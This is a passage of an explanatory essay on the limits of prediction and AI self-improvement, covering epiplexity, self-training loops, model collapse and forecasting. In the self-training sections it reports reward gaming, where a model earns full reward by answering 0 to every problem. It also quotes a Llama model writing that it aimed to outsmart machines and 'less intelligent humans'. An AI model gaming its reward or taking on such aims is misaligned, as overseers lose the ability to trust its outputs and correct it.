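No computer can run it. Some programs run forever without printing their next bit, and as Alan Turing showed in 1936, no general method can identify all of them. A real computer has to stop each program after some time limit, so it may miss the right program if that program is slow. With a longer limit, it would miss fewer slow programs using the same data.

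A simple proof also shows that no program can be the best predictor of everything. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. But the sequence follows a definite rule, so a slightly longer program that contains a copy of the predictor can predict every bit correctly. Every real predictor can therefore be improved on some sequence. The proof doesn't show whether it can be improved on harvests or diseases, because the sequence is constructed only to make that one predictor fail.

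### What a limited observer can learn

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited time, and so do the observers in most of information theory. Finzi and colleagues ask what changes when the observer has a budget. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and pick the one that minimises

length of the program + expected log loss on the data

They call the length of the winning program the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures the structure that an observer with that budget can extract. The remaining loss is the "time-bounded entropy", which measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that assigns 50% to each outcome does as well as any other. A string of alternating ones and zeros has little of either.

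Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes and estimate epiplexity from how they learn. The cruder of their two methods measures the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls a long way over a long period, the network has learned a lot of structure. The more rigorous method tracks a second network as it learns from the first. It usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

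Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They gave language models a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New value of a cell | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
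| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Everything, almost at once |
| 30 | 1 if the left neighbour differs from "this cell or the right neighbour is 1" | Nothing; the loss never fell |
| 54 | 1 if this cell differs from "either neighbour is 1" | More and more, slowly, with some loss remaining |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because its 48 reversals cancel out, leaving the starting row shifted by 48 places. Rules 30 and 54 have almost the same formula, with two cells swapped, and take the same amount of computation to run. Yet rule 30 produced what looked like pure noise, while rule 54 produced a lot of learnable structure. In all three cases the starting row fully determines the answer, so an observer with unlimited time would have no loss.

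A further experiment shows both parts of the loss at once. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, which the models could learn to do, and hid up to five of the starting cells. With five cells hidden, there are 32 possible starting rows, or 5 bits of uncertainty. The models' loss fell to the number of hidden bits and stopped there. But the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, apparently because the models in effect tried every possibility and ruled out the ones that didn't fit.

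More computation can also make knowledge unnecessary. When the task was to run rule 54 for 64 steps, models with a modest budget did best by predicting the final row directly. They seem to have learned more and more facts about patterns that drift along the row and collide. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out the row every four steps suddenly did better, and their epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned only the rule and applied it repeatedly.

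Finzi and colleagues describe results like these as information created by computation. That description is fair if "information" means what a limited observer can use, but the data processing inequality still holds. A model that learns how rule 54 behaves has learned the consequences of that rule, which is knowledge about the world only if something in the world follows it.

The rules of chess describe the game completely. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with those rules, which fit into a few hundred bytes, and learned by playing against itself until it had tens of millions of trained parameters and played at a superhuman level. Everything it learned was already implied by the rules. A short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but nobody will ever have the computing time to run it. Language models have no complete set of rules for medicine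 or politics, so training them on their own answers raises further problems.

Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Models that saw the final position first had the harder task of working out the moves from it, and they had a higher loss. They also had higher epiplexity, and after some extra training they were better at judging which side was ahead in a new position, though no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at a particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

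### Benthall's four factors

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses limits of this kind to argue against an intelligence explosion. His target is a simple model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system uses its own intelligence to improve itself while recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence, as the easy improvements run out. If optimisation power and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly.

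To find out which is more likely, he looks at prediction, which he takes to be part of any useful kind of intelligence. He treats the predictor as a Bayesian, who starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it by how well the hypothesis fits the data. Such a predictor can improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can carry out the update more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
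- **Speed.** It can use faster algorithms, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start from better initial beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- **Data.** It can collect more or better data, with no fixed limit, but only by dealing with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a system cannot improve much by rewriting its own algorithms, and that its progress will depend on data and hardware. He therefore thinks regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

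He is right that accuracy and speed have ceilings, but his argument works only if those ceilings are low, and he gives no reason to think they are. Recalcitrance can stay small far below the limit even if it becomes infinite there. Exact Bayesian updating over a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any computer, and Solomonoff's version is impossible to compute, so real systems have a lot of room for better approximations. Speed also had plenty of room to improve, since better algorithms produced the 700-fold cut, mentioned earlier, in the training time needed to match GPT-2.

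The point about priors holds for an ideal Bayesian but less well for a real machine. A neural network's architecture and training method act as a kind of prior because they determine which patterns it learns easily. Engineers routinely improve them by checking what worked on earlier problems, and a machine could do the same. A strict Bayesian would call this learning from data, but the data may be old data that the system had never used for this purpose.

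Benthall's argument also depends heavily on the word "autonomously". He does not count data collection as self-improvement because it depends on the environment, but by that standard, scientists who learn from experiments do not improve their own understanding. An AI with an internet connection can read new material and run new experiments. How quickly the returns would fall is an empirical question, and Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as "unknown". He also grants that his case is not decisive. His argument is still a sensible warning that anyone who forecasts an explosion should explain where the data and chips will come from.

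### Mahoney's bound on self-improving programs

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, tried to prove a limit on self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked an online mailing list for a model in which agents improve themselves with no outside information on how to do it. He offered his own a few months later. According to Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Mahoney defined a goal as a function that scores a program's output, and a self-improving program as one that writes a higher-scoring successor, which does the same, and so on forever.

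His bound concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The thousandth program in such a chain can be described by giving the first program and the instruction "take the successor 999 times". Only the number in this description grows, and writing a number *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. After a million generations, the latest program is therefore at most about 20 bits more complex than a fixed starting amount. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

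The mathematics is sound, but complexity is a poor measure of skill. As *Complexity and Intelligence* points out, random noise has the highest complexity. Peter de Blanc, quoted by McCabe (2008), imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are no better than the original, yet they eventually exceed any given level of complexity, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs below that level.

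Complexity can also fall as predictions improve. A comment on a similar argument, in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov Complexity and Recursive Self Improvement*, gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the starting position, the velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program can be much shorter and predicts better.

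The most serious problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Another comment in the same discussion compares AlphaZero after one game against itself with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their shortest descriptions differ only in the few characters that give the number of games, even though the second version plays much better and takes far more computation to produce.

Mahoney conceded part of this in a message that Denis (2008), another member of the list, quotes. He said that his definitions could not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that does better with more time. He also said that he would not count machine learning as recursive self-improvement, because it uses outside information. His bound therefore doesn't apply to a system that keeps learning from the world, which is how nearly everyone expects a self-improving AI to work.

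The bound does identify an important limit on sealed systems, however. If someone tosses a coin and hides it from such a system, none of its successors can determine how it landed. A program that could eventually learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity would itself have to be complex. A sealed chain of programs would take an enormous number of generations to build up that complexity, whereas a system with a camera takes in millions of bits a second.

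### How much is left to predict

If computation can remove only the excess loss, it would help to know how much excess there is. For language models, researchers have tried to estimate it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula that Finzi and colleagues write as

loss = *E* + (*N* / *N*₀)^−0.339 + (*D* / *D*₀)^−0.285

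*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, while *N*₀ is about 49 million and *D*₀ about 1.5 billion. The two fractions shrink towards zero as the model and its training text grow. The constant *E*, which people call the irreducible loss, is 1.69 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

Hoffmann's team used the formula to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or 1.92 nats, for Chinchilla. On this estimate, an infinitely large model with infinite text would do only 0.23 nats better. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the formula fitted it badly. In their own fit, *E* is 1.82 and Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.16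 nats above it.

*E* is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, for one way of building models and one collection of text. Nobody has measured the true uncertainty of English, so this does not prove that language models had little room left to improve in 2022. The data constrain *E* only loosely, since a correction removed about a third of the apparent room for improvement. For such a model, the uncertainty in a string from a cryptographic generator also counts as irreducible, even though a short rule produced the string.

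The average loss also hides improvements in the predictions that matter most. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a detective novel names the murderer near the end. A model that predicts the name has presumably worked out the crime. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long, and a better model gives the right name a probability of 95% instead of 20%. Its loss is 2.2 bits lower on that token, but its average loss over the whole book is only about 0.00002 bits per token lower, which is too small a difference to see on a loss curve.

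### Chaos

Some systems follow known equations and are still impossible to predict for long. The standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of moving air. Two nearly identical starting points soon lead to completely different paths. On average the gap between them grows like e^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.9 for Lorenz's system. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, then

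forecast horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold cut in the initial error adds the same amount to the horizon, about 2.6 units of time. With a tolerance of 1 and an initial error of a thousandth, the forecast lasts for 7.7 units. Cutting the error to a millionth doubles that to 15.4. A forecast ten times as long as the first would require measuring the starting point to within 10⁻³⁰. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

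Better computation can improve a forecast without new data. It can reduce rounding errors, correct mistakes in the equations and estimate the starting conditions more accurately from the same instruments. Once the error comes mainly from the instruments, further calculation cannot extend the forecast.

A model can still learn how such a system behaves in the long run. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the Lorenz system after 30/λ units of time, by which point an initial error has grown about ten trillion times. They gave the model the starting position to 10 bits, or about one part in a thousand. It did no better with the starting position than without it, so it could not predict where the system would be. But it learned roughly how often the system visits each region of its butterfly-shaped path. Similarly, a climatologist can say how often it rains in Paris in March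 without knowing whether it will rain on 14 March next year. Predicting the weather on that day requires new measurements of the atmosphere much closer to the date.

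## Training a model on its own answers

A language model can write text far faster than people can, so its developers would like to train it on its own output. The data processing inequality implies that a model trained only on its own answers cannot gain information about the world. It can still learn to use the information it already has better, and models often do improve this way for a few rounds. How long the improvement lasts depends mostly on what checks the answers.

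### One round of the loop

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of maths problem right on a quarter of its attempts. A training program has it write 32 solutions to each of several thousand such problems, scores them, throws away the bad ones and trains the model on the rest. The new model should be right more often, and the program repeats the process with it.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a well-known early version, STaR, in 2022. Its verifier was a list of correct answers. When the model got a problem wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and prompted it to write reasoning that led there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can often write plausible reasoning towards a known answer even when it can't solve the problem from scratch, and that this reasoning can then serve as training text.

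Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, which learns from the wrong answers too. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 8 of the 32 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 32 answers are wrong, or all 32 are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

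### Why checking can be easier than answering

Without a list of correct answers, the model may have to check its own work. This can work because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Checking a finished 4×4 sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers in its rows, columns and blocks, whereas filling in the grid takes some planning.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from this. They had each model write 128 answers per question, judge every answer itself and keep the ones it judged best. They then calculated

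gap = accuracy of the answers it kept − accuracy of all its answers

When a model filters its own answers, the generation-verification gap is how much better the answers it keeps are, on average, than all the answers it generated. If the model's judgements are no better than chance, the gap is zero, and training on the kept answers can't be expected to help.

On sudoku, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2 solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the answers it kept were correct. For the three smaller versions, the answers they kept were only about as accurate as all their answers, apparently because they couldn't carry out even this simple check reliably. On trivia questions, no version gained as much as one percentage point, although the largest got 41% right. That makes sense, because a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to give one.

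Larger models were also better at checking their own maths. For at least some ways of checking, the gap as a share of the room for improvement grew steadily with the compute used in the original training. This is modest evidence that the feedback gets stronger as models get better. But when Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

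The models' answers also became less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. After several rounds, the models solved more problems than before when given a few attempts, but fewer when given many. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so learned to stop giving them.

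### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of where the gains come from. A model can quickly calculate the probability it gives to any complete answer, but finding the most probable complete answer can be very hard. Suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time and B 40%. A can lead to three equally likely endings, and B to only one. A program that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and finish with an answer that has a probability of 20%. It will miss the answer that starts with B, which has a probability of 40%.

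"Sharpening" is any process that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. In the simplest version, the model writes 50 answers and keeps the one it gives the highest probability. Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models on six tasks, and it often did better than picking the most likely token at each step. They then trained some of the models on the kept answers. These models improved without writing 50 answers each time, so the extra computation was needed only once, for training.

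Training a model on its own answers can fail in two ways. The answers a model rates highest may be no better than its others, in which case sharpening only makes it more confident. The model may also produce good answers too rarely. If it finds the right proof once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 50 will almost never help. Huang and colleagues prove that filtering and retraining works when the original model produces good answers often enough, and that reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

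### Majority votes

A simple way for a model to check itself is to answer the same question several times and trust the commonest answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least three out of five attempts are right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

When a single attempt has a *p* = 60% chance of being right, the vote raises that chance to 68%, but when *p* is 40%, the vote lowers it to 32%.

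Suppose that each round of training makes single attempts as accurate as the previous round's votes, and that the model starts with 60% accuracy on seven out of ten questions and 40% on the other three.

| Rounds of training | Questions that started at 60% | Questions that started at 40% | Average accuracy | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 54% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 57% | 0.88 |
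| 2 | 81% | 19% | 63% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 68% | 1.36 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70% | 2.97 |

Accuracy rises towards 70%, the share of questions on which the model favoured the correct answer from the start, and can never go higher. The log loss falls slightly in the first round and then more than triples, because the model comes to give its wrong answers probabilities close to 1. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see steady progress, even though the model's probabilities had become much worse.

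*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if training rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, the probability of the answer it favoured at the start tends to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the program rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as a model trained with the correct answers. At its best, it was roughly twice as accurate as it had been before training.

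On the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had started giving the same final answer to nearly every problem, which raised the reward because its answers agreed with each other. The same happened on an easier set when training ran longer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, and it received full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in the same model and two others. The paper's own method is more stable. It takes the label for a question from the model's answers to a reworded version, so the model can't earn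 a reward just by repeating itself on one wording.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could test the model on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the data, to decide when to stop training. They could also train on only the easiest third of the problems. A third method was to collect the original model's votes once and use them as fixed labels, which kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels continually. If feedback between rounds had produced much of the gain, fixed labels should have done clearly worse, so nearly all the gain seems to have come from information already in the original model.

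The labels also may not matter much for this model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Training seems to have brought out habits the Qwen model had already learned, such as working through problems in code. A result on Qwen models alone is therefore weak evidence that a self-training method works in general.

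### Problems the model invents

In the experiments so far, people wrote the questions. A model that also invents its own questions could in principle practise forever, as AlphaZero could by playing chess against itself. The rules of chess determined who had won each of AlphaZero's games, and a language model needs some other way to determine whether its answers are right.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets the problems and solves them. It writes a short Python program and an input, and the program is run to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Answers are checked by running the code, so a wrong answer cannot earn a reward just because the model gives it most often.

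To stop the model from setting itself trivial problems, the program has it attempt each problem several times. The reward for setting a problem is zero if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved half the time earns 0.5.

The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from an average of 23.9% to 39.1% on six maths tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests. The large gain in maths is surprising because the model had practised only on small programs. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its size that learned from problems written by people.

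That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the two models had different starting points. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same general-purpose model as the earlier competitor, their version scored 46.8%, against the competitor's 48.6%. Among models that started from the coding model, however, theirs was well ahead, and the next best scored 44.3%. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the original model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

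Larger models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Learning to set better problems made only a small difference. When the researchers trained the model to solve problems but not to set them, the average score fell by 1.4 points.

One model from another family, Llama, wrote during training that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A strange sentence is poor evidence of what a model will do, but it is one reason Zhao and colleagues think people would still need to oversee such a loop, even if nobody had to write problems for it.

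*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside checker. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that sets maths problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger is rewarded for problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, and the Solver trains on them by treating its own most common answer as correct. These two choices conflict, because the Solver's majority vote is least reliable on problems at the edge of its ability.

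*R-Zero*'s scores across maths and general reasoning show how quickly the gains shrank:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 27.1 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 34.5 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 38.7 |

The second round added less than a fifth of what the first had added, and in the third round the smaller model's score fell slightly. On these numbers, the feedback strength is far below 1. Some of the first gain may not have come from better reasoning, since Song's team found in their own experiments that a first round of training could raise scores just by teaching the models to write answers in the format the test required.

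The successors differ mainly in what they use to check answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both the problem-setter and the solver a search engine, so they can practise on factual questions, where a model's own judgement is nearly useless. The search engine also brings in outside information, although nobody has to write questions or answers. *Agent0* gives its solver software tools, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

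The most radical successor, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), uses no human text. It starts with an untrained model. A generator searches the space of all computer programs, much as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does, for programs whose output is useful to learn from, and the model trains only on that output. The model's loss on several kinds of natural data it had never seen fell predictably as the researchers used more compute for self-play.

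Natural data and program output evidently share some structure, perhaps including repetition, nesting and long-range copying, and a model can learn that structure from either. A model could not learn facts such as the capital of France from program output. But if the trend continues, computation could replace some of the data a model needs before it starts learning facts, which would increase its predictive capacity for a fixed amount of data.

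### Models that write their own study notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get better at learning. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and has it write notes listing the passage's implications. SEAL then trains a copy of the model on the notes and tests the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. The notes that led to the best scores become training examples for the model that writes notes.

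| What the model trained on | Accuracy after one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Notes by the model after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing, even though the passage contained all the answers. Training it on the passage rewritten as notes raised accuracy by several points, although the notes added no information about the world. Practice at writing notes raised accuracy further.

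SEAL fits the definition of recursive self-improvement better than most of the other systems here, because the model gets better at improving itself. But most of the benefit came from the first two rounds, and later rounds added less and less. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training a model. People also had to supply the questions used to judge the notes.

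In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model chose the settings for its own training, such as how fast to learn and whether to use rotated copies of the examples. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), has the model write both its notes and the instructions for them. This needed a newer model, because earlier ones, including the one used in SEAL, often produced nothing usable. As with sudoku, a model seems to need a certain level of ability before it can improve itself.

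### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If self-training only sharpens a model, the trained model should not be able to do anything the original couldn't do with enough attempts. In 2025 researchers began to argue about whether this limit applies to reinforcement learning in general, even when the program has the correct answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* argues that it is. For the paper, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, gave models up to several hundred attempts at each problem in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better when each had only one attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems.

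Training can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will solve about 92 of them at least once. Now suppose training raises the chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but with 256 attempts it can solve only 50 problems.

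A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. Yue's team read some of the reasoning by hand and found genuine solutions to at least some hard problems. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a second model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on recent competition problems at every number of attempts.

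Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as maths and code. The original model failed some of the puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them nearly every time. Training helped most on the problems the original model had been worst at. On some of the maths tests, though, the trained model did no better than the original, or did worse, when both had many attempts, much as Yue's team had found.

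Later experiments used artificial tasks so that researchers knew exactly what a model had already learned. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining two of them. The model could then handle some longer combinations it had never practised. Imitating correct solutions did not teach it to do this. Charlie Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only if the practice problems were slightly beyond what it could already do and its earlier training had covered the basic skills.

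Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to add ability sometimes. It can teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the model succeeds often enough at the start to earn some reward. On familiar kinds of problem, where earlier training has already covered most of what the model needs, much of the gain looks like sharpening. These experiments mostly used small models and short training runs by the standards of the leading AI companies, so they give little evidence about where the limit lies for a large model with a good verifier and a long supply of gradually harder problems.

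### When nothing checks the answers

If a model trains on all of its own output without filtering it, small errors build up over generations. In the simplest example, we draw 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and fit a new normal distribution to them, using their average and their mean squared distance from that average. We then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, fit another, and so on.

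The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because the average of a sample lies closer to its own points than the true mean does. For a sample of *n* numbers,

expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/*n*)

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, which leaves about 37% of the original after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). Over the same 100 generations, the centre typically shifts by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

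In a typical run, the variance after 100 generations is only about 13% of the original. The average is higher, at 37%, because a few runs end with a large variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in each fit would correct the bias and keep the expected variance at 1, but a typical run would still end with about 36% of the original variance.

Rare events disappear first. If something happens once in a thousand cases, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 doesn't include it. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. In a language model, the rare event might be an unusual word or a little-known fact.

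In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this process, which they called "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated these steps. The models got steadily worse at predicting real articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

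In the experiment, each generation of text replaced the one before, but old text stays on the web when new text appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. Errors then stopped growing in small language models and in models that generate images or molecules. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

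The bell curve shows why. If every fit uses all the numbers so far, the *k*th fit uses 100*k* of them, and only one in *k* is new. The expected variance then falls by 1%/*k*² in that generation instead of 1%. The total loss is about

1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 1% × π²/6 ≈ 1.6%

The variance therefore never falls below about 98% of the original on average, even after infinitely many generations.

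A model that avoids collapse can still stop improving. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that in some simple models, even 1% synthetic data can set a floor on the error, so that adding more data of the same mixture eventually stops helping. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser's result, which was about avoiding collapse.

Research on larger language models suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on about one-third web pages reworded by another model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. The researchers saw no sign of collapse from reworded text at the scales they tried, but textbook-style passages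 that a model wrote from scratch produced some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. Such passages can contain only what the model already knew or made up, while reworded pages keep facts that the original authors found out about the world.

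## Learning to forecast from real outcomes

A model that trains only on its own answers soon has little new to learn from, because its mistakes often pass its own checks. Future events provide an independent check. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, anyone can see in June whether it passed, and the outcome adds new information about the world. Forecasting is also the most direct test of predictive ability, since nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

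The loop needs very little human work. One language model reads news articles and writes questions about events. Another, the forecaster, reads background from before each event and gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores the forecast and uses the score to train the forecaster. The process then repeats with new questions.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Most of these programs use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

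(*q* − *o*)²

where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
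| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast does best. In general, if the true chance is *p*,

average score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper, but it is infinite if something happens after a forecast of 0%. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so a single very wrong forecast can't dominate the training.

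Some scores that look sensible reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast *q* and the outcome *o*, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

### The first experiments

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. They had two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, forecast each of 9,800 questions twice using news summaries. They then trained each model to prefer the reasoning behind whichever of its two forecasts was closer to the outcome, and tested it on 2,300 later questions.

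The researchers also trained control models on the same reasoning with the rankings randomly shuffled. Any gain in these models must have come from something other than the outcomes, such as exposure to more recent news. The Phi-4 control improved about a third as much as the properly trained model, and the DeepSeek-R1 control did not improve.

A follow-up paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used the Brier score itself as the reward. The researchers trained the DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and another 100,000 generated by a language model, then tested it on 1,265 questions. The two papers used different test questions, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

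| Model and method | Before | After | Others on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ranked pairs | 0.221 | 0.200 | Control 0.214, GPT-4o 0.196 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked pairs | 0.212 | 0.197 | Control 0.212, GPT-4o 0.196 |
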